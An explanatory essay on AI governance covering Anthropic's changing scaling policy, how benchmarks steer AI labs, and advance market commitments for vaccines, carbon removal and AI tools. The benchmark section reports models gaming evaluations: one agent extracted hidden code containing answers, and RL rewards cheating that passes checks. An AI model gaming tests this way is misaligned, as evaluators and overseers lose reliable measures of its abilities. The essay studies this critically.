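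Some critics feel misled, because Anthropic let people believe that the old commitment was binding. The timing of the change made this worse. Under an earlier threshold, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model hadn't crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had published a report on that model's risks anyway.

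The main argument for the policy is that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept the old promise. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, a company has a strong reason to decide that its model falls just short. Removing the pause makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards, and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better ones if they would be no more of a burden to it than to the rival.

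This is a reasonable defence of admitting the problem, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in place of the pause. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level. Neither would have been a heavy burden or depended on what rivals did. Anthropic chooses its own goals and mostly judges for itself whether it has met them. It has met some of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule.

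### The first test of the new policy

The most important threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI meets the threshold if it replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research helps double the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

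Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of developers who normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. To double that pace, they would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

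At this point, the recommendations for the industry call for security that would probably keep out even hackers backed by the most powerful governments. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet that standard on its own, so its policy didn't require it to stop.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work but continued its smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,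 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

This delay counts against the fear that Anthropic would never stop without a promise. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would be. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps of that size, a leading lab could also wait six weeks and still be ahead. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would accept a delay that put it clearly behind.

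### Why outside scrutiny grew

ARC Evals also helped start other practices, and they have fared differently. It studied whether a model could obtain money, copy itself to other computers and adapt to obstacles there. Its proposal used this as a second example of a dangerous ability, and Anthropic's first policy treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a checkpoint that only prompts further tests, because it had decided that early forms of the ability didn't need the stronger safeguards. The decision may well have been correct, and it also made the policy easier to follow.

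Scrutiny by outsiders has grown. The 2023 proposal asked companies to provide opportunities for third-party critique. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. This rule would have excluded Karnofsky in 2023. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. Amodei says this has begun.

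Giving an outside assessor access to evidence doesn't always let the public see it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers have to trust METR for much of the assessment, but this is still better than having to trust the company itself.

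Testing, publishing and outside review have lasted at Anthropic, while pausing has gone from a conditional obligation to something the company mostly decides for itself. Competition probably explains much of this difference. A company can let in a reviewer or publish its test results without stopping work, so it loses little if its rivals refuse to do the same. Openness may even help it recruit staff and win customers. But a company that pauses falls further behind every week that its rivals keep going.

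### The case for a law

ARC Evals wrote in its proposal that voluntary policies would not be enough. A month later, it edited the text because readers feared people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with American regulation rather than wait for other countries. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, are more cautious. They find good evidence that AI research is heading towards full automation, but less evidence that this will greatly speed up progress or create severe risks. They still support some preparation because the possible harm is so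 serious.

Anthropic's leadership has moved in the same direction. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Government agencies could block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without better safeguards. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

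David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large labs could afford audits more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would hold back the leading lab the most, since it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, which a company seeking light regulation would be unlikely to request.

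A harder objection is that nobody has found a threshold that stays useful for long. If Congress had copied the 2023 policies into law, developers might now have to follow a rule about self-copying models that Anthropic dropped within 13 months. Anthropic has changed its definition of automated research twice this year. A law would work better if it let an agency update the thresholds, though the agency would need staff who understand the tests. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China, so it would solve only part of the competition problem.

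Even so, the strongest argument for a law is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise. If a company can't stop because its rivals won't, more voluntary promises are unlikely to help, but a rule that binds its main rivals might. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* already asks Congress to require regular risk reports and independent evaluation, which would go beyond the laws in California and New York. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will follow this with detailed proposals on the pace of research. Legislators will need someone without a stake in the answer to work out how to measure that pace. A small nonprofit could do this, as ARC Evals did for the first thresholds.

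## Benchmarks: how small research groups set targets for large laboratories

METR is probably better known for its chart of the length of tasks AI agents can finish than for its work on safety policies. The chart is based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A university group or a nonprofit can build a benchmark for a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs. If labs then compete for the best score, the group has influenced what they work on, intentionally or not.

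### From a scoring rule to a trained skill

Forethought argues that a measure of performance tends to speed up progress on whatever it measures. The main reason is that a computer can use the measure to train a model automatically, but developers also treat it as a target. For a skill such as repairing faulty software, this happens in four steps:

1. Researchers make the skill scorable. They collect old faults and write a program that checks whether a repair works.
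2. Labs report their scores when they launch a model, and customers and journalists compare them.
3. Engineers build thousands of similar tasks for training. The model tries each one many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. This is called reinforcement learning.
4. Models get better at repairing software sooner than at work that is harder to score.

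Anthropic and OpenAI provide examples of the second step. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with its rivals on 14 benchmarks, none of which seems to measure how well a person works with the model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with the model's scores on tests of mathematics, abstract puzzles and hacking.

The third step favours some skills over others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

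### Repairing real software

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues wrote in *SWE-bench* (2023) that harder, more realistic benchmarks were needed to "help shape" the development of language models. The team, most of whom worked at Princeton, started with about 90,000 changes programmers had made to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem and came with tests.

A model gets the problem report and the code from before the repair, then writes its own change. A computer applies the change and runs the tests. The tests that used to fail must now pass, and the software must still do everything it did before. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

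The team had little money, and in one comparison could afford to run GPT-4 on only a quarter of the problems. They also took the third step themselves by publishing 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects and training two models on them. Other researchers did similar work. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), for example, describes a way to train small models for this kind of repair and reports their results on a later version of the benchmark.

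OpenAI made that version, SWE-bench Verified, by paying software engineers to pick out 500 sound problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company needed an accurate test for safety reasons, because a model's ability to do software engineering on its own was a key part of what it counted as "Medium" risk from autonomous models. The score also soon became a standard part of model launches, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

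By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. It had reviewed 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting not mentioned in the problem report, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the software's release notes.

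OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later stopped recommending that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete repairs, or the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required.

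### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. This measure can keep rising after models have mastered short tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's time horizon.

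If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The agent has a 50% chance of finishing a two-hour task, an 80% chance with a half-hour task and a 20% chance with an eight-hour task. The hours describe how difficult the work is for a person. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster.

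*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

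The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Long tasks are a particular problem because timing people on them is expensive. In January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

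Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents can also cheat on benchmarks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. Reinforcement learning can encourage cheating because an attempt that passes the check by cheating earns the same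 reward as one that completes the task.

### Real jobs with human judges

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects, such as building a game, designing a product or analysing data. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers and bought 550 samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The samples cost about $23,000 in total, although staff and reviewers must have cost far more. The projects they kept represent more than 6,000 hours of work, for which clients would pay about $144,000.

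An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Trained judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The judges agree with each other more than 94% of the time. The team had tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

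In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. On the 230 projects that the team keeps private for scoring, an increase from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from about 6 successes to about 95.

This benchmark is harder to train on than SWE-bench because people judge the results. A lab can run software tests millions of times, but it can't pay people to look at millions of building designs. It could train a model to imitate the judges, though Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that automated systems weren't yet good enough to judge the work. The index therefore works mainly as a target for developers.

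### Signs that labs follow the score

A benchmark score can rise because models have improved at everything, because labs trained them on that kind of task, or because the answers leaked into the training data. Leaks clearly affected SWE-bench Verified. They are unlikely to explain rising scores on the Remote Labor Index, because nearly all its projects are private.

It is harder to tell whether labs concentrate on the skills that benchmarks measure. One way to check is to compare benchmark scores with performance on similar work that labs can't see. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

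*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a very large gap between benchmarks and everyday work, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam used benchmarks to estimate the task length at which the labs' models should succeed 80% of the time. The estimated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's internal data suggested and 41 times what Google's did. The estimates are extrapolated from Epoch's index to METR's scale, so the exact multiples aren't very reliable.

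Both comparisons are consistent with labs training for benchmarks, but a simpler explanation is that researchers choose benchmark tasks that are clearly defined and easy to mark, while everyday work is messier. A gap would therefore exist even if labs ignored the scores. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, which suggests that much of the progress is general, although the horizons differed greatly.

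The most direct evidence that benchmarks influence what labs work on comes from OpenAI, which wrote in its review of SWE-bench Pro that flawed evaluations can end up "affecting research priorities". Flawed evaluations could only have this effect if labs used scores to set those priorities. Labs may also use a benchmark to choose between two versions of a model, which would favour the skills the benchmark measures even if they hadn't trained the model on similar tasks.

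### Did safety researchers speed up agents?

SWE-bench, METR's horizon and the Remote Labor Index all reward work that an AI does without a person. A model that asks a programmer a sensible question about a vague problem report gets no credit for it on SWE-bench. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that required human interaction. A tool that let a freelancer work twice as fast would have no score.

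Jimenez and colleagues openly wanted more autonomous models, whereas METR and the Center for AI Safety measure autonomy largely because they worry about it. But a public measure of a danger also shows labs and investors what progress looks like. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company bosses have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and that enthusiasts cite METR's chart as proof that such systems are close. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do, but it may still have attracted investment to agents.

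The main reply is that companies wanted agents anyway. Programmers are expensive, and companies were already selling AI coding assistants when SWE-bench came out. OpenAI had published its own programming benchmark, HumanEval, in 2021. Auto-GPT, a free program that let GPT-4 work through a list of tasks by itself, became very popular in the spring of 2023, half a year before SWE-bench. When SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful, OpenAI already had a replacement to recommend.

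With SWE-bench, the Princeton team probably gave labs a good test of software repair some months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Labs seem unlikely to have waited several years without it, because any lab that wanted to sell coding agents would have had to measure them somehow. Progress on SWE-bench did go in the direction the team intended, since models became far more autonomous.

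METR is harder to replace. A lab can test its models in private, but without a group that has no model to sell, the public would know much less about the results. Outsiders therefore probably learn more from METR's chart than labs do. That is a good reason to publish it, even if it also encourages investors. The same argument applies to the Remote Labor Index, although Anthropic now uses a score on the index to advertise a product.

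Safety researchers may have had a larger effect by not measuring how much AI improves a person's work than through what they did measure. They had good reason to study what AI can do alone, and labs had a commercial reason to do the same. Hardly anyone funded an equally prominent measure of how much AI helps people, so labs have had no such score to compete over.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A benchmark can also lose credibility if one of the labs it compares has paid for it. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

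Some of the mathematicians hadn't known this when they wrote their problems. It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions for all but about 50. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders and later a co-founder of Mechanize, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

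Critics worried that OpenAI could gain an advantage even if it kept its promise, for example by using the problems to check which training methods worked best. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably used much more computing power in its own test, so this score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

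Later models showed that the progress was real. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI said in its announcement that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. But in December 2024 nobody outside OpenAI could check the score that had drawn attention, and the group best placed to check it depended on OpenAI's money.

OpenAI got something useful for its money, since problems this hard are expensive to write and a philanthropist might not have paid for them. Epoch could have avoided most of the trouble by naming its funder from the start and setting aside the hidden problems before OpenAI announced any score. Coefficient Giving has since granted Epoch $68 million, which should make it easier for Epoch to refuse a lab's terms.

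Dependence can come from access as well as money. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release only because OpenAI gave it access. Because METR had seen confidential information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers can at least take it into account.

### Tests of judgement

If benchmarks influence labs, a small funder could pay for one that rewards good judgement or helpfulness to people. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, launched a benchmark for judgement called ForecastBench in 2024, with support from Open Philanthropy. In it, models estimate the probability of future events, such as a share price rising or a conflict spreading.

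ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. When the benchmark came out, the best human forecasters clearly beat every model. A year later, the best models had overtaken the general public but not the best human forecasters.

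ForecastBench asks about future events, so its answers can't leak. But a question about next year takes a year to score, and by then the lab has replaced the model. Labs can train on questions about past events instead, but they have to make sure that the model hasn't already been exposed to the outcomes. ForecastBench also tests models forecasting alone, so a lab could get the top score without helping people forecast better.

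Other kinds of judgement need expert markers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which included several such tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Experts can judge such work within days, but their time is scarce and they may disagree.

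Measuring how well people work with AI is slower still, because the people have to do the work. Suppose insurance assessors reach the right decision in 60% of difficult claims alone, and a new tool raises this to 66%. A researcher would need about 1,000 claims decided with the tool and 1,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If each claim takes an hour and an assessor costs $60 an hour, the test costs $120,000. It would cost more if some assessors were much better than others, and the researcher would have to repeat it for each new model.

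A lab can't use a test like that for reinforcement learning either, since a model may need thousands of attempts before it improves. Simulated people would be much cheaper, but a model trained with them might learn to satisfy the simulation, much as coding agents learned to pass badly written tests.

A cheaper compromise is to record people's work once and reuse it. A funder could pay assessors to decide 2,000 claims without help and explain their reasoning, then have experts mark the mistakes. A model would gain points for finding the mistakes and lose points for objecting to sound decisions. Forethought suggests collecting errors this way to train AI that helps people avoid bad decisions, and thinks a prize for better benchmarks might be worth more than paying for data directly.

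Those 2,000 decisions would also cost $120,000 at an hour each, before the experts' fees, but testing each later model would cost almost nothing. The funder should keep most of the claims private, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and occasionally run a trial with real assessors to check that models with higher scores help them. Labs might still ignore the result. They adopted SWE-bench when customers already wanted coding agents, so the funder would also need insurers who ask for the new score before they buy.

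## Promising to buy: advance market commitments and first customers

A funder who can't find buyers for a better tool can promise to buy it. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a set standard. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in 2004 to encourage firms to develop vaccines for diseases like malaria, which mostly affect people who can't pay much. Unlike a grant, a commitment pays only firms that succeed.

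### Why firms hold back

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) begins with what economists call a hold-up problem. A firm has to pay for research and a factory before it bargains over the price. By then it can't get its money back, so a large buyer such as an aid agency can push the price down towards the bare cost of production. A firm that expects this may never start.

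In a simplified version of their model, a firm without a commitment invests only if

*b* × (*v* − *c*) × *Q* > *R* + *K* × *Q*

where *v* is what a dose is worth to the buyer, *c* is the cost of making it and *Q* is the number of doses. *R* is the cost of the research, *K* is the cost of factory capacity per dose, and *b* is the share of the gains that the firm expects to win in bargaining.

Suppose a vaccine dose is worth $10 and costs $2 to make, the buyer needs 100 million doses, the research costs $200 million, and building capacity costs $1 per dose. The vaccine would produce $800 million in gains for a $300 million investment, so it is well worth making. But a firm that expects to capture a quarter of the gains would get back only $200 million, so it doesn't invest.

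If funders promise a price *p* for all 100 million doses, the firm no longer has to worry about bargaining. It invests if (*p* − *c*) × *Q* is greater than *R* + *K* × *Q*. With these numbers, that means any price above $5. At $5.50 the firm makes a profit of $50 million, and the funders still pay much less than the doses are worth.

The promised price has to be higher if the research might fail. If the research has a 50% chance of success and the firm builds the factory only after it succeeds, the price must be above $7.

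A vaccine could also meet the written standard even if nobody wants it. Under Kremer and Glennerster's design, the country that receives the vaccine therefore pays a small part of the price. If the country doesn't order any, the firm gets nothing. In return for the subsidy, the firm agrees to keep its price low after the fund runs out.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children in developing countries each year. The Center for Global Development reports that the Gates Foundation pledged $50 million, a thirtieth of the total.

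One vaccine already protected against the strains common in rich countries, and others designed for poorer countries were in late trials, so the main task was to get companies to build enough factories. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*). The fund also subsidized their first sales.

A flat subsidy per dose would have given a lone supplier no reason to build a bigger factory. Suppose a $100 million fund pays $1 a dose. A supplier that makes 50 million doses a year collects all the money in two years, while one that makes 10 million takes ten years. If the fund earns interest, the smaller supplier loses nothing by waiting. The designers therefore tied each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. Poor countries needed an estimated 200 million doses a year, so a company that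 promised 30 million a year could claim 15% of the $1.5 billion fund, or $225 million. Over ten years, this comes to 75 cents a dose.

In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. By 2016 they were providing more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

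Some of those children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, admit that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Their best comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which the vaccine alliance Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had risen as slowly as it did for rotavirus.

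The commitment doesn't account for all of that difference. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* points out that the World Health Organization had already strongly recommended the vaccine, and that other programmes were helping countries to introduce it. A later evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the charity Doctors Without Borders, accepts that manufacturers' capacity grew, but argues that the designers chose the wrong disease for speeding up research, because a vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and poor countries couldn't afford it. So the commitment probably got companies to make more doses sooner, and had little effect on what they invented.

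### Whether the donors paid too much

Pfizer and GSK received more than $1.2 billion of the fund, on top of over $4 billion from selling the vaccine to Gavi, according to Doctors Without Borders. The charity thought this was far too generous and wanted the rest of the money to go to a cheaper supplier. In June 2020 Gavi awarded $75 million of the remaining $262 million to the Serum Institute of India, which was reportedly offering its vaccine at $2 a dose. Doctors Without Borders welcomed the prospect of cheaper doses (*Gavi to release funds from pneumonia vaccine subsidy*, 2020).

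Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest one the companies would have accepted, not with the cost of making a dose. The donors didn't know that lowest price. If they offered slightly too much, they wasted some money, whereas too low an offer would have left children without the vaccine.

The strength of this argument depends on what else the donors could have bought. If their next best health project cost $500 for each extra year of healthy life, offering $2 instead of $3.50 would have made sense only if the chance of the companies refusing was below 5.4%. If the next best project cost $150, they could have accepted a risk of up to 25.4%. A donor with very good alternatives should therefore bargain harder.

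Both companies later kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less than $3.50 from the start. The donors likely paid somewhat more than they needed to, though the vaccine was still well worth buying.

### Carbon removal and the next buyer

Frontier, owned by the payments firm Stripe, borrowed the idea to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it for more than 1,000 years. It started in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced in June that buyers including Google, Shopify and Anthropic had raised the total to $1.8 billion.

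By October, Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes of carbon removal, an average of $370 a tonne. Frontier's *Progress* reports that suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% of the contracted amount. Deliveries are speeding up, with about 70% of them made since November 2025, but Frontier warns that some of the removal may never happen. Most of its money is for contracts that pay on delivery, so a supplier's failure would cost it little.

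Frontier chooses its suppliers and agrees a price with each, rather than offering one price to every firm that meets a standard. *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists Frontier's criteria, which include a path to costing less than $100 a tonne and to removing more than half a billion tonnes a year. Choosing case by case is useful when nobody knows which method will work. But firms have to persuade Frontier's experts as well as meet a published target, so they have less certainty than the vaccine makers had.

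The number of companies attempting carbon removal has grown from a dozen or so in 2022 to hundreds now. Frontier's part in this growth is hard to isolate because Microsoft started buying carbon removal credits before Frontier existed, and bought roughly 90% of them in 2025, according to *Reflecting on Progress*, a review of that year's market. Frontier more plausibly influenced particular methods, such as spreading crushed rock on farmland, for which its members signed the first commercial deals.

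The larger problem is finding later buyers. Gavi was always going to need vaccines, but few companies need to remove carbon unless a law requires it. Frontier estimates that removing billions of tonnes would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, with most of the money coming through government policy. It now plans to sign only 10–15 large contracts, lasting eight to ten years, and every deal must have a plausible route to lasting demand from governments or regulated industries. A funder who promises to buy an AI tool would also have to consider who will buy it after the promise expires.

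### Apollo's computer chips

A first buyer can also help improve an unfinished product. In 1962 NASA's Apollo programme chose integrated circuits, or chips, for the computer that would guide its spacecraft. Chips had been on sale for less than two years and were expensive and unproven. The MIT laboratory that designed the computer used thousands of copies of one simple circuit, so manufacturers could practise making a single product in large numbers. The laboratory also tested the chips heavily and rejected unreliable batches.

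By a common estimate, Apollo took about 60% of the chips that American firms made in 1963. This made it an anchor customer, a large first buyer whose orders sustain a new product until others want it. The market was worth only about $16 million that year, so Apollo's share was perhaps $10 million, or roughly $100 million in today's money. Between 1962 and 1968, the average price of a chip fell from about $50 to $2.33, and the government's share of purchases fell from 100% to 37% as commercial buyers became the majority.

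Cheap chips would have come without Apollo. Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented the chip before NASA needed any, and the Air Force chose chips for its Minuteman II missile at about the same time and soon became a bigger customer. Apollo may have brought lower prices forward by a year or so. Chips also kept improving in the ways NASA wanted, because nearly every later customer wanted them smaller, cheaper and more reliable too.

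A buyer with $10 million can greatly influence a market worth $16 million. Markets for neglected AI tools may be just as small. But a funder who wants people to stay in charge of decisions can't assume later customers will want the same.

### A promise to buy a tool for caseworkers

Suppose a foundation wants a tool that helps officials decide disability benefit claims. An official drafts a decision, and the tool points out missed evidence or misread rules. The foundation could make the following promise.

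| Part of the promise | Terms |
|---|---|
| Standard | Caseworkers make 25% fewer wrong decisions with the tool than with the best general-purpose assistant on sale, with no rise in either wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals. A caseworker makes every decision. |
| Judge | An independent testing body, with retired appeal judges who mark decisions on cases that no supplier has seen |
| Price | $600 a year per caseworker, of which the foundation pays $450 and the agency $150 |
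| Volume | 20,000 caseworkers for three years |

The foundation would have to set aside $27 million. If no tool passed, it would pay only for the testing and could spend the rest on something else.

A niche builder thinks it can develop the tool for $8 million, with a 50% chance of passing, and then run it for $200 a year per caseworker. If the tool passes, the builder earns $24 million after running costs. Its expected earnings are therefore $12 million, which exceeds the development cost and makes the attempt worthwhile. Without the promise, agencies might bargain the price down to $250, and the builder would earn only $3 million even if its tool worked. Agencies can also point to cheap alternatives such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered to US federal agencies in August 2025 at $1 per agency for a year.

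But if the builder expects a rival to pass as well and take half the caseworkers, its expected earnings drop to $6 million and it stays out. Kremer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for vaccines. Reserving money for later suppliers lowers prices in the long run but reduces the reward for being first, so the whole scheme may cost more.

### Good judgement, fast labs and clever suppliers

Writing the standard is harder than it was for a vaccine. An agency could count how often appeal judges overturn its decisions, but claimants who appeal aren't typical, and a tool that approved everyone would produce no appeals. The standard above therefore counts both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Experts may still disagree about difficult cases, as they do when they mark other tests of judgement, so several would have to mark each one.

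The agency's $150 is a useful check on demand for the tool, but it reflects only what managers want. A manager trying to save money may be happy with caseworkers who accept every suggestion within seconds. The testing body could plant some wrong suggestions each year and count how many the caseworkers reject.

General-purpose models are a bigger threat to the scheme. The vaccine contracts lasted ten years, but a frontier lab might within months release a model that meets a fixed standard. The foundation could then spend $27 million on something that agencies would have had anyway. The standard above avoids this by comparing each tool with the best assistant on sale at the time of the test.

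This protects the foundation by moving the risk to the builder, who no longer knows how good its tool will have to be. If the builder's chance of passing falls from 50% to 25%, its expected earnings fall to $6 million, less than the cost of development. The price would have to rise above $733 to make the attempt worthwhile, and the foundation would need about $35 million. If the foundation thinks the builder's chances are much worse than 25%, it should probably not make the promise.

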